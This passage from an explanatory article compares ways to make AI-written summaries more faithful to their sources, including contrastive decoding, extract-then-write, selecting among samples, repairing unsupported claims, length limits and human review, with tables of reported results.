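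| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

*Average scores across six models. The last column is relative to ordinary sampling.*

This test used questions with short answers, which are easy to look up in a passage. A summary sentence is harder to check that way, since both "48" and "minutes" appear in the sleeping-pill report.

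All these decoding methods need access to the model's logits, which commercial services often don't provide. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run theirs on GPT-5.2 for this reason.

### Selecting passages before writing

Changing the procedure does not require such access. In extract-then-write, the model first copies relevant passages from the source. Software can check that each passage appears in the source, and the model then writes only from those passages.

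*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) uses prompts that require passages to be copied exactly from the document and then numbered. A reader can check the summary against these few passages instead of the whole document.

The passage the model selects can mislead. If the model copies Ana's proposal to move the charity dinner to the 21st but not her later decision to keep the 14th, the summary will misreport the outcome of the meeting even though it is faithful to the passage. The software check can't detect this error because the quotation is genuine.

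The evidence is mixed. Using source passages improved Ou and Lapata's automatic scores for long documents, but Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes got much worse when the model first extracted a list of facts. Such a list already rewords the source, so exact quotations might have worked better. Automatic scores may also overstate the benefit of using source passages, because they tend to rise with copying, according to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024).

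### Writing several summaries and keeping one

Another procedure samples several summaries, has a judge model score each against the source, and keeps the best. How well this works depends on whether the summaries contain different mistakes.

Suppose 30% of a model's summaries contain an error, and a perfect judge chooses the best of five summaries of each document. If the errors are independent, all five summaries are faulty in only $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$ of cases. Suppose instead that one document in five contains something the model always misreads, and that 12.5% of its summaries of the other documents are faulty. The overall error rate is still 30%, but selection cannot lower it below 20%, however many summaries the model writes.

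Lee and colleagues' results suggest that when a model's error comes from its memory, the model often repeats the same error across samples. When they replaced the contrasted answers in their method with fresh ordinary samples, the average score fell by three to four points, with the largest losses on passages that contradicted the model's memory.

Samples from different models may share fewer errors than samples from one model. In Ladhak and colleagues' test, at least one of four differently trained models nearly always produced a faithful summary, but people identified which one was faithful. A judge model can rate a vague summary higher or miss the same error as the model that wrote the summary. Generating five samples also takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and checking them adds more work.

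*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes a method that samples and selects text one sentence at a time. It covers answers that do not have to stay within a source document, so it is not direct evidence about summaries.

### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways to repair a draft. It used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which people marked the unsupported passages.

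1. A detector read 2,700 texts and flagged 916, including 204 summaries.
2. Software split the flagged texts into 7,926 claims.
3. A second model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and sent those below 50% for repair.
4. The system deleted the claim, replaced it with a passage from the source, or had a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed another check, the system fell back on a simpler repair.

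One claim gave a woman's arrest date and her possible prison term, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while rewriting it kept the prison term.

| Repair | Summaries judged unfaithful | Claims kept, all texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 100% |
| Delete | 40.7% | 62.0% |
| Replace, or else delete | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Rewrite, or else replace or delete | 47.5% | 79.3% |

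Deletion looks best partly because the measure doesn't penalize lost content. Deleting everything would score perfectly.

The judge model was also much too strict. Before any repair, it found errors in 74% of the flagged texts that people had marked as clean, so the true error rates were probably lower both before and after repair, though no human rated the repaired texts. Two judges from other model families ranked the repairs in the same order but differed on the size of the improvement.

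The repairs damaged or at least changed many clean texts. Among the claims sent for repair that the researchers could match to the human labels, only 40% overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the clean texts it had flagged, and deletion removed about a quarter of their content. The detector also missed 203 faulty texts, about a fifth of the total, so these remained unchanged.

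Repairs can also introduce errors. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 773 failed the check for unsupported claims and new names or numbers. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure how many new errors passed the check. Some accepted replacements were faithful but useless, such as a sentence about a restaurant's overwhelming menu that replaced a claim about its ambiance. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it checks an average of nine claims per text against the source before any rewriting.

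Some systems check and revise a summary repeatedly. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop in which a detector checks each revision until it finds no more errors or the loop reaches a fixed limit. If the detector consistently misses an error, more rounds won't remove it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) similarly warns that a model that checks its own writing may repeat its original mistake.

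Human evaluations of revised summaries have addressed narrow questions. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) had 25 students rate corrections of ten examples, mainly to test two automatic measures. *AgenticSum* (2026) asked raters which of two clinical summaries contained more hallucinated content and how severe it was. These ratings don't show whether the revision removed anything useful.

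### Does a length limit help?

A shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, even if each claim is no more reliable. The 30% reduction that Alotaibi and colleagues reported came from limiting summaries of 100 Arabic texts to 50 words. Their results look much weaker when separated by judge. For the five models they tested both with and without the limit, the shares of summaries judged unfaithful were:

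| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Average | 7.3% | 5.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from one judge, Llama. The length limit may have removed errors that only Llama could detect, or Llama may judge short summaries more leniently. Alotaibi and colleagues also didn't test whether the shorter summaries were as useful. A tight limit could even make some claims less faithful, because qualifiers such as "may" and "in older women" are easy to cut.

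### What do human reviewers miss?

Most evidence about which errors people miss comes from annotators whose job was to find them, so someone checking a draft between other tasks probably misses more. Even those annotators overlooked plausible additions, such as the year of the Booker Prize in *FaithBench*, and *Averaging Bias* confirmed errors in summaries that people had labelled faithful.

People also catch errors that models miss, such as the ambassador's title that Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted. But careful checking is slow, especially when the source is a book. The physicians in the Davis trial didn't systematically compare their AI-drafted notes with transcripts, so nobody knows how much invented information they missed.

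A detector could direct a reviewer's attention instead of editing the text. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' data, the checking model flagged 37% of the claims that the researchers could match to human labels, and these included 86% of the unsupported ones. A reviewer could therefore find most of the errors that people had marked by checking only the flagged claims. The researchers didn't test this with reviewers, who might become less careful with the claims that the model had passed. The flags also wouldn't help a reviewer notice what the summary had left out.
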